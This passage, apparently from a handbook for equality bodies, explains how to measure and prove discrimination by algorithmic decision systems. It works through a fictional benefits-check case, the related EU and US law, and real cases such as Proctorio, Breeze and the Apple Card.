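| Claims with a real irregularity | 40 (10%) | 60 (6.7%) |
| Flagged | 60 | 90 |
| Rightly flagged | 24 | 36 |
| Wrongly flagged | 36 | 54 |
| Precision | 40% | 40% |
| Share of irregularities caught | 60% | 60% |
| Flag rate | 15% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 10% (36 of 360) | 6.4% (54 of 840) |

An engineer who looked only at precision and the share of irregularities caught would report that the system treats both groups alike, while one who looked at the flag rate would report that members of Group A are one and a half times as likely to face a check. Among people whose claims are correct, the ratio is slightly higher. All of these figures are correct. With numbers this small, chance could explain part of the gaps, but the measures would conflict even if every figure were exact.

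The cause is the difference in how common irregularities are. They occur in 10% of claims in Group A and 6.7% in Group B. If this share is the underlying rate, two formulas connect it to the other measures:

- flag rate = underlying rate × share caught ÷ precision
- false positive rate = [underlying rate ÷ (1 − underlying rate)] × share caught × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision]

The first formula gives a flag rate of 0.10 × 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 15%, for Group A and 0.067 × 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 10%, for Group B. Because the share caught and the precision are the same in both groups, the difference in underlying rates leads to different flag rates and different false positive rates. Six in ten flags are wrong in both groups, but Group A has more irregularities per head to catch, so it also gets more wrong flags per head. These are spread over fewer people, because a smaller proportion of Group A has correct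 claims.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the second formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of COMPAS. The company behind COMPAS had responded to Angwin and colleagues' finding about false alarms by noting that a higher-risk label was right about equally often for Black and white defendants. Chouldechova showed that both findings could be true, because when the underlying rates differ between groups, an imperfect system whose higher-risk labels are right equally often in each group cannot also have equal rates of both false alarms and misses.

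Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). An oversight body might want a given score to mean the same risk in every group. It might also want people with correct claims to have the same average score in every group, and likewise for people with irregularities. No score can meet all three conditions unless the groups have the same underlying rate of irregularities or the predictions are perfect. In the example, even perfect predictions would produce different flag rates, 10% and 6.7%.

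A better model would not remove the conflict either. Suppose the software company improves the system so that it flags only 40 people in Group A and still catches 24 irregularities there. Both groups now have a flag rate of 10%, and the system catches 60% of the irregularities in each. But precision is 60% in Group A and 40% in Group B, and the false positive rates are 4.4% and 6.4%. People in Group B with correct claims could now complain that the system flags them more often than people in Group A with correct claims.

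### Why an engineer should not choose the measure alone

An engineer can calculate all four measures and explain which ones the agency's data will support. Choosing among them requires deciding whose burden counts, which is a question for a lawyer.

The first question in indirect discrimination law is whether a group suffers a particular disadvantage. In Ms A's case, the flag rate and the false positive rate measure that disadvantage and should be the main outcomes. Precision and the share of irregularities caught are more useful to the agency's defence, because they show how well the system serves the aim of finding overpayments. The tester should report them too, so that the agency doesn't need to commission a second test to make its case.

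A lawyer also needs to examine the underlying rates. For example, irregularities may be more common in Group A because the agency prints its forms only in the majority language. The agency would then be defending one disadvantage by pointing to another that it had caused. Outside a trial like this one, if officers have spent years checking one group more than the other, the recorded irregularities partly reflect the extra checking.

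### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that EU law does not prescribe one fairness measure for every case, and that engineers should not try to supply one. The EU's Court of Justice has set no general figure for how large a gap between groups must be to indicate discrimination, and no single way of choosing the groups or the statistics. Judges decide these things in context, and sometimes find discrimination without any statistics. A company that builds a fixed fairness measure into its software takes over some of these decisions from judges.

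The three also see a weakness in leaving everything to judges. Courts have often relied on common sense to recognise unequal treatment, but common sense helps little when a system's effects appear only across thousands of scores. The three therefore propose that courts and regulators receive the same basic statistic in every case, conditional demographic disparity, and interpret it themselves.

The tester first compares a group's share of the people the system treated badly with its share of the people it treated well. In the example, Group A makes up 60 of the 150 flagged claimants, or 40%, but 340 of the 1,150 unflagged ones, or 29.6%. The difference of 10.4 percentage points is the demographic disparity. To make this measure conditional, the tester sorts the claimants by a factor that might legitimately explain the gap and repeats the comparison within each category.

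Suppose that the factor is whether a claimant's earnings vary from month to month:

| | Group A flagged | Group B flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Variable earnings | 48 of 160 (30%) | 54 of 180 (30%) |
| Steady earnings | 12 of 240 (5%) | 36 of 720 (5%) |
| All claimants | 60 of 400 (15%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |

Groups A and B have identical flag rates among people with variable earnings, and also among people with steady earnings, so the conditional disparity is zero. The whole gap arises because 40% of Group A have variable earnings, compared with 20% of Group B.

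Sorting can also reveal a gap that the totals hide. Ferrara (2026) writes in a doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, that common fairness measures can mistake the influence of a legitimate factor for bias. But a system that looks fair on average may still consistently rank members of one group below other people with the same relevant characteristics.

The most serious objection to conditional demographic disparity concerns who picks the factor. The agency will say that variable earnings are a good reason to check a claim. Ms A could answer that employers give her community mostly casual work, so sorting by earnings hides the disadvantage she is complaining about. Adjusting for earnings also creates a procedural problem, because the respondent has to justify a disadvantage, and a tester who has already made the adjustment has built the justification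 into the figures before anyone has argued about it. The tester can avoid this by reporting the unadjusted gap first and the adjusted one separately, as evidence on the agency's defence.

The statistic also doesn't measure mistakes. If the system flagged 10% of each group, the disparity would be zero, even if nearly all the flags in Group A were wrong and nearly all those in Group B were right.

The size of the disparity also depends on how large the minority is. If Group A had only 40 members and the flag rates stayed at 15% and 10%, the disparity would fall from 10.4 to 2.2 percentage points. No one would be treated any better, but a reader who saw only the second figure might dismiss the complaint. If the tester averages the categories into one number, a disadvantage in one category can also cancel out an advantage in another.

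Ferrara points out that any measure based on outcomes alone can miss unequal treatment. A model may count one characteristic in a group's favour and another against it, so that the groups' totals are equal even though the model judges them by different logic. Ferrara proposes measuring how much each characteristic contributed to each person's result, then testing whether a second model can guess people's group from those contributions. If it does better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently.

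Wachter and her co-authors offer their statistic as evidence for a judge to weigh, and do not claim that a disparity of zero makes a system lawful. That answers some of the objections. Still, Ms A's ombudsman would probably do better with the plain flag rates, before and after sorting by earnings. They contain the same information, do not shrink when the minority is small, and are much easier to explain to the agency's director.

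### What technical standards will leave open

In the handbook for equality bodies, Mittelstadt warns that the European technical standards for the AI Act are unlikely to settle the question of bias, even if a software company claims that meeting them does. The standards may prescribe ways of measuring a gap between groups, but they will probably not specify which gaps are unlawful. The Act requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, but it does not define bias either.

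Mittelstadt attributes this reluctance partly to the standards organisations' lack of democratic legitimacy. Manufacturers play a central role in them, while civil society groups have few resources to take part. The organisations therefore tend to leave disputed questions of value to the companies that use the standards.

The key term in the draft European standard on bias is bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer". Mittelstadt gives the example of recruitment software that has learned to associate career breaks with poor performance, so it marks down people who took parental leave. Nobody intended that, and an employer would presumably want to correct it. But the benefits agency may be content for its system to flag people with short leases, because this helps it find overpayments. That bias would then not be "unwanted", but it could still be unlawful.

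The ombudsman can still use standards to avoid an argument about how to calculate a measure. The company's risk management documents may also state how it expected errors or outcomes to be distributed across groups, and the ombudsman can ask who chose those figures and why. Mittelstadt advises equality bodies to check whether the company looked at people who belong to two disadvantaged groups at once, such as women from an ethnic minority.

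### Deciding beforehand what a result will mean

The person who will decide the complaint should write the decision rule before anyone has seen the results. Otherwise, with four measures and several possible comparison groups, either side could search the report for the figure that suits it. The rule has to specify the measure and the size and direction of the gap that matters.

The result of a test can depend on whether it counts the people who were picked for a check or the people who were not. Since 1978, US enforcement agencies have used a rule of thumb for hiring, under which a group's selection rate suggests discrimination if it is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. Suppose the ombudsman applies this rule to the people who were not picked for a check. They make up 85% of Group A and 90% of Group B, and since 85 is 94% of 90, the agency passes easily. Applied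 to the people who were picked, the rule gives a ratio of 10 to 15, or 67%, and the agency fails.

Ferrara objects to such fixed cut-offs because they can raise false alarms in small groups and miss real gaps in large ones. A sensible decision rule therefore allows a third result, that there is too little data to support either side.

### Model terms of reference for Ms A's case

The terms of reference below would produce the figures in the example. The ombudsman chose the ratio of 1.25 in the decision rule for this case, and it does not come from any statute. The version number, the date and the amounts are invented.

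**Test of the system that selects housing allowance claims for checking**

1. **Purpose.** The ombudsman must decide whether the system puts Ms A's minority at a particular disadvantage. The tester reports facts and gives no opinion on whether a difference is lawful.
2. **System.** Version 4.1 with a decision threshold of 70, which the agency certifies it was using on 12 March 2026, when it last picked Ms A. The tester first enters her data from that date and confirms that the score matches the log.
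3. **Decision point.** The system's selection of a claim for an officer to check. The tester reports home visits separately.
4. **Groups.** Group A is Ms A's minority and Group B the majority population. The national statistics office assigns claimants to groups by their own and their parents' country of birth, and gives the tester no names.
5. **People and period.** All claimants in Ms A's district who belong to either group on the day the test begins. From the records of the past three years, the tester also counts the people in each group whom the system picked more than once.
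6. **Data.** Officers check every claim on paper, without home visits and without seeing the scores. An irregularity is an overpayment of more than €50 caused by wrong or missing information from the claimant.
7. **Outcomes.** The main outcomes are the flag rate and the false positive rate. The tester also reports precision and the share of irregularities caught, gives the counts behind every percentage, and then repeats the comparison separately for claimants with variable and with steady earnings.
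8. **Decision rule.** If either main outcome, before sorting by earnings, is at least 1.25 times as high in Group A as in Group B, and chance is an unlikely explanation, the ombudsman will ask the agency to justify the difference. If the data rule out a gap that large in both outcomes, the ombudsman will reject this part of the complaint. Any other result is inconclusive.
9. **Possible remedies.** The tester recalculates all outcomes at decision thresholds of 75 and 80.
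10. **Signatures.** The ombudsman signs items 1, 3, 4, 7, 8 and 9. The ombudsman and the tester both sign items 5 and 6. The agency certifies item 2, and the tester countersigns after verifying it.

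## How much evidence is needed, and who must supply it?

If the test shows that the system picks people from Ms A's minority at least 1.25 times as often as people from the majority, the ombudsman will ask the agency to justify the difference. A gap of that size would oblige the agency to answer, but it would not by itself prove discrimination. How much the agency then has to prove depends on the law that the ombudsman applies.

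### Four evidentiary thresholds

An oversight body needs very little evidence to start asking questions and a good deal more to tell a respondent to change its system.

| Step | What the body needs | In Ms A's case |
|---|---|---|
| Open an inquiry | Signs that something may be wrong | The agency's letter, repeated checks that found nothing, and similar stories from her friends |
| Presume discrimination | Proven facts that point to discrimination unless the respondent explains them | Flag rates of 15% and 10%, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain |
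| Make a finding | All the evidence, including the respondent's answer | The agency's failure to justify the gap |
| Order or recommend a remedy | Evidence of who lost what, and of what would put it right | Her own score and file, and the results at higher decision thresholds |

A body that wants statistics before it opens an inquiry is asking the complainant for something that only the inquiry can produce.

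Countries differ in how much evidence they require for a finding. An English civil court must consider a fact more likely than not to be true, while a German civil judge must be convinced of it. An ombudsman often has no prescribed standard of proof and should tell both sides which one it will use.

Evidence that is enough for a finding may not be enough for every remedy. A gap between groups can justify a recommendation to change the system, but compensation for Ms A would normally require evidence that the system treated her worse. Respondents often act even where the body cannot order a remedy. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights cannot impose fines or award damages, but more than three quarters of its findings of discrimination lead to measures, according to a government letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the upper house of the Dutch parliament.

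### How EU law shifts the burden of proof

Normally, whoever makes a claim has to prove it. But under the EU's equality directives, the complainant has to establish facts "from which it may be presumed" that discrimination took place, and the respondent then has to prove that it did not.

Ms A would have to prove that the agency checked her four times and that the flag rates differ, but she would not have to explain why they differ. The agency could answer that the figures are wrong, that the gap has nothing to do with ethnic origin, or that the system is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. If the evidence on its answer was evenly balanced, the agency would lose. Without this rule, a respondent would benefit from using a system that outsiders cannot examine.

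The rule does not apply in criminal cases, and states need not apply it where the court or authority investigates the facts itself, as many ombudsmen do. Ms A's ombudsman may therefore have to establish the facts on both sides, although it can still treat an unexplained gap as evidence against the agency. Xenidis notes that the directives also do not cover discrimination based on age, disability, religion or sexual orientation in the purchase of goods and services.

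For a privacy complaint, the GDPR requires the organisation to be able to show that it complies with the law's basic principles, including fairness and accuracy. A data protection authority can therefore ask the organisation to show this without first establishing a presumption of discrimination.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have given further help to people harmed by AI. A court could have ordered a provider or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose evidence. If the company refused, the court would have presumed that the company had broken its duties. Xenidis points out that victims would still have had to prove several difficult things, such as that the system's output caused the damage. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

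### Danfoss and Meister

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice explain what a complainant can do when the respondent holds all the information. Neither involved AI.

Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, paid everyone in the same grade the same basic wage but added individual supplements for qualities such as flexibility and training. Employees could not tell how the company calculated their supplements. A trade union collected the wages of 157 workers and found that the men earned 6.85% more on average than the women. In 1989 the European Court of Justice ruled that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate.

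A risk score closely resembles those supplements, because Ms A does not know what goes into hers. But the Danish workers could compare payslips, while Ms A cannot see anybody else's score. Because opacity alone was not enough in Danfoss, she would still need the agency's flag rates.

In 2012 the court ruled on the case of Galina Meister, a software developer born in Russia who had applied twice to a German company for a job whose requirements she met. The company rejected her both times without an interview and would not tell her whether it had hired somebody else, or on what grounds. The court held that she had no right to that information. However, a national court could count the refusal to give any information towards a presumption of discrimination, together with other facts, such as that the company had not disputed her qualifications.

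If the agency refused to give Ms A's ombudsman any flag rates, the ombudsman could count the refusal against the agency. A respondent that releases selected documents is in a stronger position than one that releases nothing. The court has not decided whether refusing a test has the same effect as refusing information. Refusing a test arguably should have that effect, at least where the test would be cheap and the respondent has no good reason to object.

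The highest Dutch court for social security cases decided a complaint much like Ms A's. Officials had visited a claimant at home after a risk model selected addresses for benefit checks, and he suspected that he had been chosen on discriminatory grounds. Nobody could establish how the model chose addresses. The court held that the suspicion had therefore not been refuted and that the home visits were unlawful. An agency that cannot explain its system may thus lose a case even if nobody has tested the system. But without a test, the oversight body does not learn how large the gap is or how to remove it.

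### Disparate impact in the United States

Disparate impact is the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. In employment cases, the complainant has to show, usually with statistics, that a particular practice disadvantages a protected group. The employer then has to prove that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the employer's purpose.

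An American complainant may have to identify a better algorithm that the company she is suing could use. This is a heavier burden than in the EU, where the respondent has to prove that its means were necessary and so has to address the alternatives itself.

The enforcement agencies' guidelines use the four-fifths rule as a quick check on hiring. A company fails if one group's hiring rate is less than 80% of another's, regardless of how many people are involved. A company that hires three of ten men and two of ten women fails because the women's rate is only 67% of the men's, although hiring one more woman would have made the rates equal. A company that hires 9,500 of 10,000 men and 8,500 of 10,000 women passes, with a ratio of 89%, although chance could hardly explain a difference of 1,000 people. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count against a company if it is statistically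 and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small.

*Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". The paper adds that machine-learning research has given the rule far too much weight. An oversight body should therefore give limited weight to a company's statement that its system "passes the four-fifths rule".

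American courts usually also want evidence that the gap is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large, and practically significant, meaning that it is large enough to matter. The system flagged 60 of the 400 members of Ms A's minority in her district. At the majority's rate of 10%, it would have flagged 40. No formula can determine whether 20 additional checks matter, but a home visit is clearly a greater burden than a letter. Courts also look for evidence that the disputed practice caused the gap. One way to approach this is to sort people by a legitimate factor, as the tester does with earnings in Ms A's case.

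Federal agencies have largely stopped bringing this kind of case. In April 2025 President Trump told them in an executive order to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. The EEOC then instructed its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September 2025, and in December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. In 2026 job applicants can still sue under federal employment law, because an executive order cannot repeal a statute. The agencies can also still pursue intentional discrimination. States also have their own laws. Since January 2026, for example, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on workers.

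### What investigators lacked in 15 American cases

Chien and colleagues looked for American legal actions over algorithmic discrimination and found 15, including lawsuits, settlements and complaints to regulators. They do not claim to have found them all, because agencies and courts keep separate and incomplete records. At least six had ended in a settlement by May 2025. The cases are therefore a better guide to what evidence investigators struggled to get than to how much evidence would satisfy a judge.

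Investigators often did not know who belonged to which group. Allstate, an insurer accused of charging minority customers more, kept no record of its policyholders' race, which made it impossible even to notify the people covered by the 2007 settlement. In a later settlement over housing adverts, the US government and Meta agreed to estimate people's race and ethnicity from their surnames and where they lived. Such estimates are wrong for some people, which introduces error into every comparison between groups.

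Companies also handed over incomplete or inconsistent records, because they had documented their systems badly or were holding something back. An investigator who receives data for only some years may reach a different conclusion from one who receives the full set. Public data can help. Borrowers who sued Navy Federal Credit Union, for example, could cite research based on figures that American mortgage lenders must report by law. Few other industries publish anything comparable, and Ms A's agency does not.

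Several systems used the output of other systems. SafeRent, which scores rental applicants, used credit scores that are lower on average for Black and Hispanic applicants. The company settled for $2.28 million and agreed to change its scoring. Ms A's agency may also take debt information from another authority, so a tester who examined only the agency's model could miss the source of a gap.

Investigators also had no efficient way to find less discriminatory alternatives. Different models can be almost equally accurate and still produce different gaps between groups, which suggests that such alternatives often exist, but finding one can require training and comparing many models. For a simple risk score, investigators can more easily recalculate the results at other decision thresholds, as the terms of reference in Ms A's case require.

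The investigation into alleged discrimination against women applying for the Apple Card, a credit card, was more thorough than most. New York's financial regulator looked at the individual complaints and had the bank identify the reasons for each decision, such as missed payments. It also analysed the lending policy as a whole by statistically comparing applicants with similar finances. It found no unlawful discrimination at either level. The decision in the best-known European case relied on only one of these two kinds of evidence.

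### Robin Pocornie's exams

In 2020/21 Robin Pocornie was studying for a master's degree in bioinformatics at VU Amsterdam. She took her exams at home because of the pandemic. To prevent cheating, the university used Proctorio, a program that monitors students through their webcams. Before showing the exam questions, the program checked whether it could detect a face.

Pocornie, who is Black, repeatedly got the messages "face not found" and "room too dark". The program also shut her out during an exam several times, and she had to log in again. She ended up taking exams with a lamp shining in her face.

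She complained to the university and then to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. The university replied that other students had trouble logging in too, and that her login records showed no exceptional difficulties. Proctorio, which makes the program, denied that it discriminated and cited an audit it had commissioned from an outside firm.

In December 2022 the institute ruled that Pocornie had established a presumption of discrimination. She was the first person to do so for an algorithm, according to the institute's press release, reprinted as PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022). The institute relied on both sides' agreement that the software had inconvenienced her, and on academic research showing that face detection generally works less well on people with darker skin. She did not have to prove that this was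 true of Proctorio, because she had no effective way to examine the program and the institute read the EU court's rulings as allowing general data in that situation.

The university's evidence was too weak to rebut the presumption. Neither Pocornie nor the institute could check the audit, because Proctorio had not published it. The login data did not provide a proper comparison between her and other students. Erasmus Magazine reported that the university had not supplied the other students' average login time. The institute gave the university ten weeks to provide stronger evidence.

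The university responded with a statistical analysis by one of its own professors. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, examined the analysis at the request of the Racism and Technology Center, which was supporting Pocornie. The group says in its *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023) that it argued the analysis did not prove the software was free of discrimination.

On 17 October 2023 the institute accepted the university's case. It found that Pocornie had no more problems during her exams than other students, and that her problems were not due to her skin colour. It attributed a slow login and a restart to causes such as a poor internet connection or her glasses, according to Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’* (2023). But it added that Proctorio or similar software might still lead to discrimination "in other situations".

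The institute also did not blame the university for failing to test the program before using it. It accepted that the university had relied on Proctorio's assurances under the pressure of the pandemic, according to *VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint*, an article in the university's independent newspaper, Ad Valvas.

Pocornie did win on another point. The institute held that the university's seven-month delay in dealing with her complaint was racial discrimination. Dutch equality law requires organisations to handle discrimination complaints with care, so a serious failure to do so can count as discrimination, whatever the motive. The institute could establish the delay from the dates in the file, without technical evidence. In *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), VU Amsterdam apologised and promised to review its procedures.

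### Her exams or the software?

A good argument supports the institute's approach. Pocornie complained that the university had discriminated against her. If her exams went no worse than anyone else's, she had suffered no disadvantage, even if the program worked badly for other people with dark skin. General research could raise a presumption because she had no access to better evidence, but the university had better evidence about her exams and was entitled to use it. Otherwise, even a dark-skinned student whom the program had recognised every time could win by citing the same research.

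Her supporters object that the institute examined only her case and not whether the software discriminates in general. This objection is less persuasive if it means that every individual complaint should lead to a test of the whole system. An inquiry into Proctorio's use across Dutch universities, opened on the institute's own initiative, would have been a better way to find out whether the software discriminates.

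The objection is much stronger as a criticism of the evidence about Pocornie herself. Proctorio says in its *Response to RTL Nieuws* that the university's investigation covered 15 exams, and that she got into 14 of them within a minute and the other in two minutes. But her complaint was about having to use a lamp. If she was using one in these exams, the login times show only how fast the program let her in with the extra light, not how it would have treated her in the same light as her fellow students. They also don't count restarts during the exam.

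Comparing one student with everybody else is also a weak basis for declaring that there was no difference, because with so few exams, only a very large difference would stand out from normal variation. The university had the burden of proof, so it needed evidence that she had been treated equally, and failing to detect a difference did not provide it. Login records could not show whether other dark-skinned students had the same trouble, because they do not usually include skin colour.

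A further problem with the explanation about her glasses is that removing them can show that they contributed, but cannot rule out skin colour as another cause. Suppose the program fails to detect 2 of 100 light-skinned students with glasses and 20 of 100 dark-skinned students with glasses, but hardly anyone without them (these figures are invented). A dark-skinned student who took off her glasses would get in, and a support worker would reasonably conclude that the glasses had been the cause. Yet she would have been ten times as likely to have the problem as a light-skinned student with glasses.

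*Why the algorithmic recruiter discriminates*, an article about hiring software, describes a similar difficulty. It argues that in cases of indirect discrimination, the problems of proof mainly appear after the burden has shifted to the respondent, who can then use arguments about causation almost as a defence. In Pocornie's case, too, the research on face detection was strong enough to require an answer from the university, but the university could give one without having the program tested on anyone's face.

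### The test that could have decided it

Other people had tried to test the software. VICE's *Proctorio Is Using Racist Algorithms to Detect Faces* reports that a software researcher concluded that Proctorio used a detection model that failed to recognise Black faces more than half the time. Six days before the final ruling, PONT Data&Privacy's *RTL News* (2023) reported that the Dutch broadcaster RTL Nieuws had found that the program detected Black faces worst, and that three academics supported this conclusion. Proctorio objected that RTL had used a database of images, none of them taken with a webcam.

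That objection is reasonable, because database photographs may be sharper or better lit than images from a cheap laptop in a student's bedroom, and the gap between groups could be larger or smaller in the bedroom. But Proctorio would not let RTL see its own audit, so outsiders could not check whether that test was any more realistic.

A suitable test would have needed a few hundred volunteers at most. The university could have asked 100 dark-skinned and 100 light-skinned students to log in from home on their own laptops, using the 2020/21 version of Proctorio, with and without a lamp and, if they wore glasses, with and without them. The tester would have counted how often the program failed to find a face at the first attempt and how often it lost one later. This would have revealed a gap as large as in the invented example, but probably not a small one.

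The test also needed to include Pocornie herself. She would have tried repeatedly to log in from her own room, with her own webcam and glasses but without the lamp. Several light-skinned students with similar glasses would then have tried the same from the same chair, in the same light.

The university's explanation would have held up if those students had failed about as often as she did, but not if the program had regularly detected them and missed her. If there had been a gap between the two large groups but not in her room, she would have lost her own complaint, but the institute would have had good reason to open a general inquiry.

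By the time the institute asked for more evidence, the old version might no longer have been available. The university could not then have proved its point by testing only the current version, since Proctorio might have improved its face detection since the complaint. After the ruling it would have been too late anyway. Proctorio ended its contract with the university, and in *Our Commitment to Our Principles* its chief executive, Olsen, said the reason was the careless handling of the complaint.

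### Breeze: a company that suspected its own algorithm

A month before the final ruling on Pocornie's complaint, the institute found without any statistical test that an algorithm had discriminated indirectly. Breeze, a Dutch dating app with roughly 30,000 active users a month, had asked the institute for advice about its own system.

The dating app Breeze shows each user only a handful of profiles a day, and its algorithm favours people whom others are likely to want to meet. After some users said in a survey that they saw too little ethnic diversity, the company checked the app and concluded that it probably showed dark-skinned users less often than light-skinned ones. Most users were light-skinned, and Breeze assumed that many people prefer to date within their own ethnic group. If so, dark-skinned users would get fewer likes, and the algorithm would show them less often.

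The institute ruled out direct discrimination because the algorithm had no access to users' photographs or to information about their ethnicity. It accepted Breeze's account of the algorithm's effect and concluded that the effect was indirect discrimination. Breeze had asked whether it was allowed to correct the algorithm. The institute replied that Breeze was obliged to, and that a correction would not count as positive discrimination because it would only put dark-skinned users in a more equal position.

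In *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*, de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) describe weaknesses in the decision. They consider Breeze's suspicion plausible, since recommendation systems often show popular items even more than their popularity warrants. But they say that a statistical analysis would be needed to establish that dark-skinned users were at a disadvantage in the legal sense. The institute also never examined whether Breeze could justify the effect, because the company had not asked it to. Helping people find a date is probably a legitimate aim, and Breeze might have been able to show that no fairer algorithm would achieve it.

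It still made sense to require less evidence from Breeze's users than from Pocornie. VU Amsterdam disputed nearly everything, while Breeze did not dispute the disadvantage and wanted to remove it, so a test would have delayed a change that everyone involved supported. An oversight body can reasonably accept a respondent's admission against its own interest, as long as the body does not then cite the case as proof of how the algorithm behaves.

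The lack of a test also left Breeze without a baseline for judging a correction, because the institute had told it to remove an effect whose size nobody had measured. Breeze does not ask users about their ethnicity, so it would first have to collect that information from volunteers, or find an acceptable way to estimate it, to find out whether a new version worked.

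## Which kind of test suits which complaint?

Ms A's ombudsman could have the tester run her claim through the system again, tally the outcomes for thousands of other claimants, or read the rules that produce the score. Each test would show something different, and even a flawless test of the wrong kind would not settle her complaint. The six main designs are reconstructing one decision, submitting paired cases, analysing past outcomes, running the system on cases with known answers, trying it out where people use it, and inspecting its code and rules. Many complaints need two of these designs.

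### Reconstructing the complainant's own decision

The tester first reproduces the logged score, using the data and system version from the day of the decision, as the terms of reference in Ms A's case require. The tester then changes one entry at a time, rerunning the case after each change. Suppose Ms A scored 74, above the decision threshold of 70, and the agency had recorded one of her debts twice. If her score falls to 66 when the tester removes the duplicate, the system would not have picked her without that mistake.

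A reconstruction suits complaints about wrong data or about a result that nobody can explain. It is often the cheapest test available because it needs no comparison group or statistics. It can prove why the system treated one person as it did, but it can't show whether the system treats that person's group worse. If a reconstruction finds that the agency recorded a woman's debt twice, for example, the same error could have happened to someone outside her group.

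Reconstructions usually go wrong because the tester uses today's file or today's model. Changing entries only one at a time can also mislead. Suppose instead that Ms A scored 76, and that the duplicate debt and her short lease each added five points. Removing both brings her down to 66, below the decision threshold, but removing either one alone leaves her at 71, still above it, so a careless tester would conclude that neither mattered.

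### Paired tests

The usual test for direct discrimination is a paired test, which changes only the characteristic at issue and checks whether the result changes. Chien and colleagues' collection of American cases includes one against iTutor, whose recruitment software allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60. According to the EEOC's complaint, the company rejected an applicant who gave her real date of birth, then offered her an interview when she sent the same application with a more recent date of birth. The case ended in a settlement.

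If a system always gives the same answer to the same data, a single pair of cases that differ only in the characteristic can prove that the characteristic changed the result for that pair. Showing how common the effect is takes many realistic pairs. The tester does not need the code, and researchers have run paired job adverts on Facebook without the company's help. An oversight body should still ask the respondent for a test copy of the system, because invented job applications waste an employer's time and an invented benefit claim may be an offence.

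The most common mistake is to leave a proxy unchanged. The system that scored Ms A does not take ethnic origin as an input, so a tester who changed only her ethnic origin would submit the same claim twice and get the same score. The agency could call this a pass, even with flag rates of 15% and 10%. A tester of recruitment software makes the same mistake by changing a woman's first name to a man's but leaving her women's football club on the CV.

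The tester can change the proxies as well, but somebody has to decide which ones belong with the characteristic. If the second claimant has a different postcode, a longer lease and a smaller household, the agency will object that the two claimants are not comparable. Counting what happened to real people avoids that argument.

### Analysing past outcomes

The tester obtains the records of everyone the system assessed in a given period, establishes who belongs to which group, and compares the groups' flag rates or another measure. This design suits complaints that an organisation keeps picking, refusing or overlooking people from one group. It measures the combined effect of software and staff, which is what complainants experience. It can show that a gap existed and how large it was, but seldom what caused it.

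The records are often misleading because they cover only the people who were checked. Suppose two groups of 1,000 claimants each include 50 people with an irregularity. The agency randomly checks 200 people from the first group and 100 from the second. It will find about ten irregularities in the first group and five in the second. Irregularities will then look twice as common in the first group, and the agency may cite its records to justify checking that group more often.

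The remedy is to check some people the system did not pick. In *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico’s Nederland* (2024), the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, recommends random samples for systems that profile and select people. Ms A's agency could draw a few hundred unflagged claims from each group and have officers check them without seeing the scores.

### The Apple Card inquiry

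Much of the argument about past outcomes is over which factors the tester should hold equal. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Goldman Sachs issued the card and made the credit decisions. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) covers both the statistical comparison of applicants and the bank's explanations of individual decisions.

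The regulator analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch in August 2019 until the first complaints. That cutoff was sensible because the bank raised some women's limits and changed its appeals policy once the complaints became public. The regulator used regression, a statistical technique that can estimate whether women's results differ from men's when other recorded facts about them are the same. It found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes.

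Among the complainants, spouses who shared their finances often had different credit histories, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage. The bank's reasons for its decisions appeared consistent with its credit policy, but the regulator criticised its customer service and the lack of explanations for customers. The regulator could establish both problems without a statistical test.

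The inquiry is good evidence that the bank treated similar applicants alike. It is much weaker evidence on whether women generally received less credit, because the regulator published neither the unadjusted gap nor the variables in its regression. If women had lower credit scores on average, and the regression held those scores equal, the result would not show that disadvantage. The regulator acknowledges in the same report that credit scores can reflect past discrimination. American law still lets lenders use them. A European equality body would need the unadjusted gap as well.

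The individual explanations came from the bank, and the report mentions no independent rerun of the applications. An oversight body that can obtain the system should rerun at least a few cases itself, because a list of plausible reasons, such as a missed payment and high debt, doesn't show that those reasons produced the result.

### Following candidates through Barcelona's employment agency

A single comparison at the end of a process can also miss what happened at earlier steps. At Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, a staff member turns an employer's vacancy into search terms, and TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, returns matching profiles. The staff member then picks a shortlist, and the employer decides whom to hire.

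Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, divides this process into seven stages and analyses about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between September 2017 and September 2022. The audit was part of an EU research project, and no oversight body had commissioned it. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists looked less equal:

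| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
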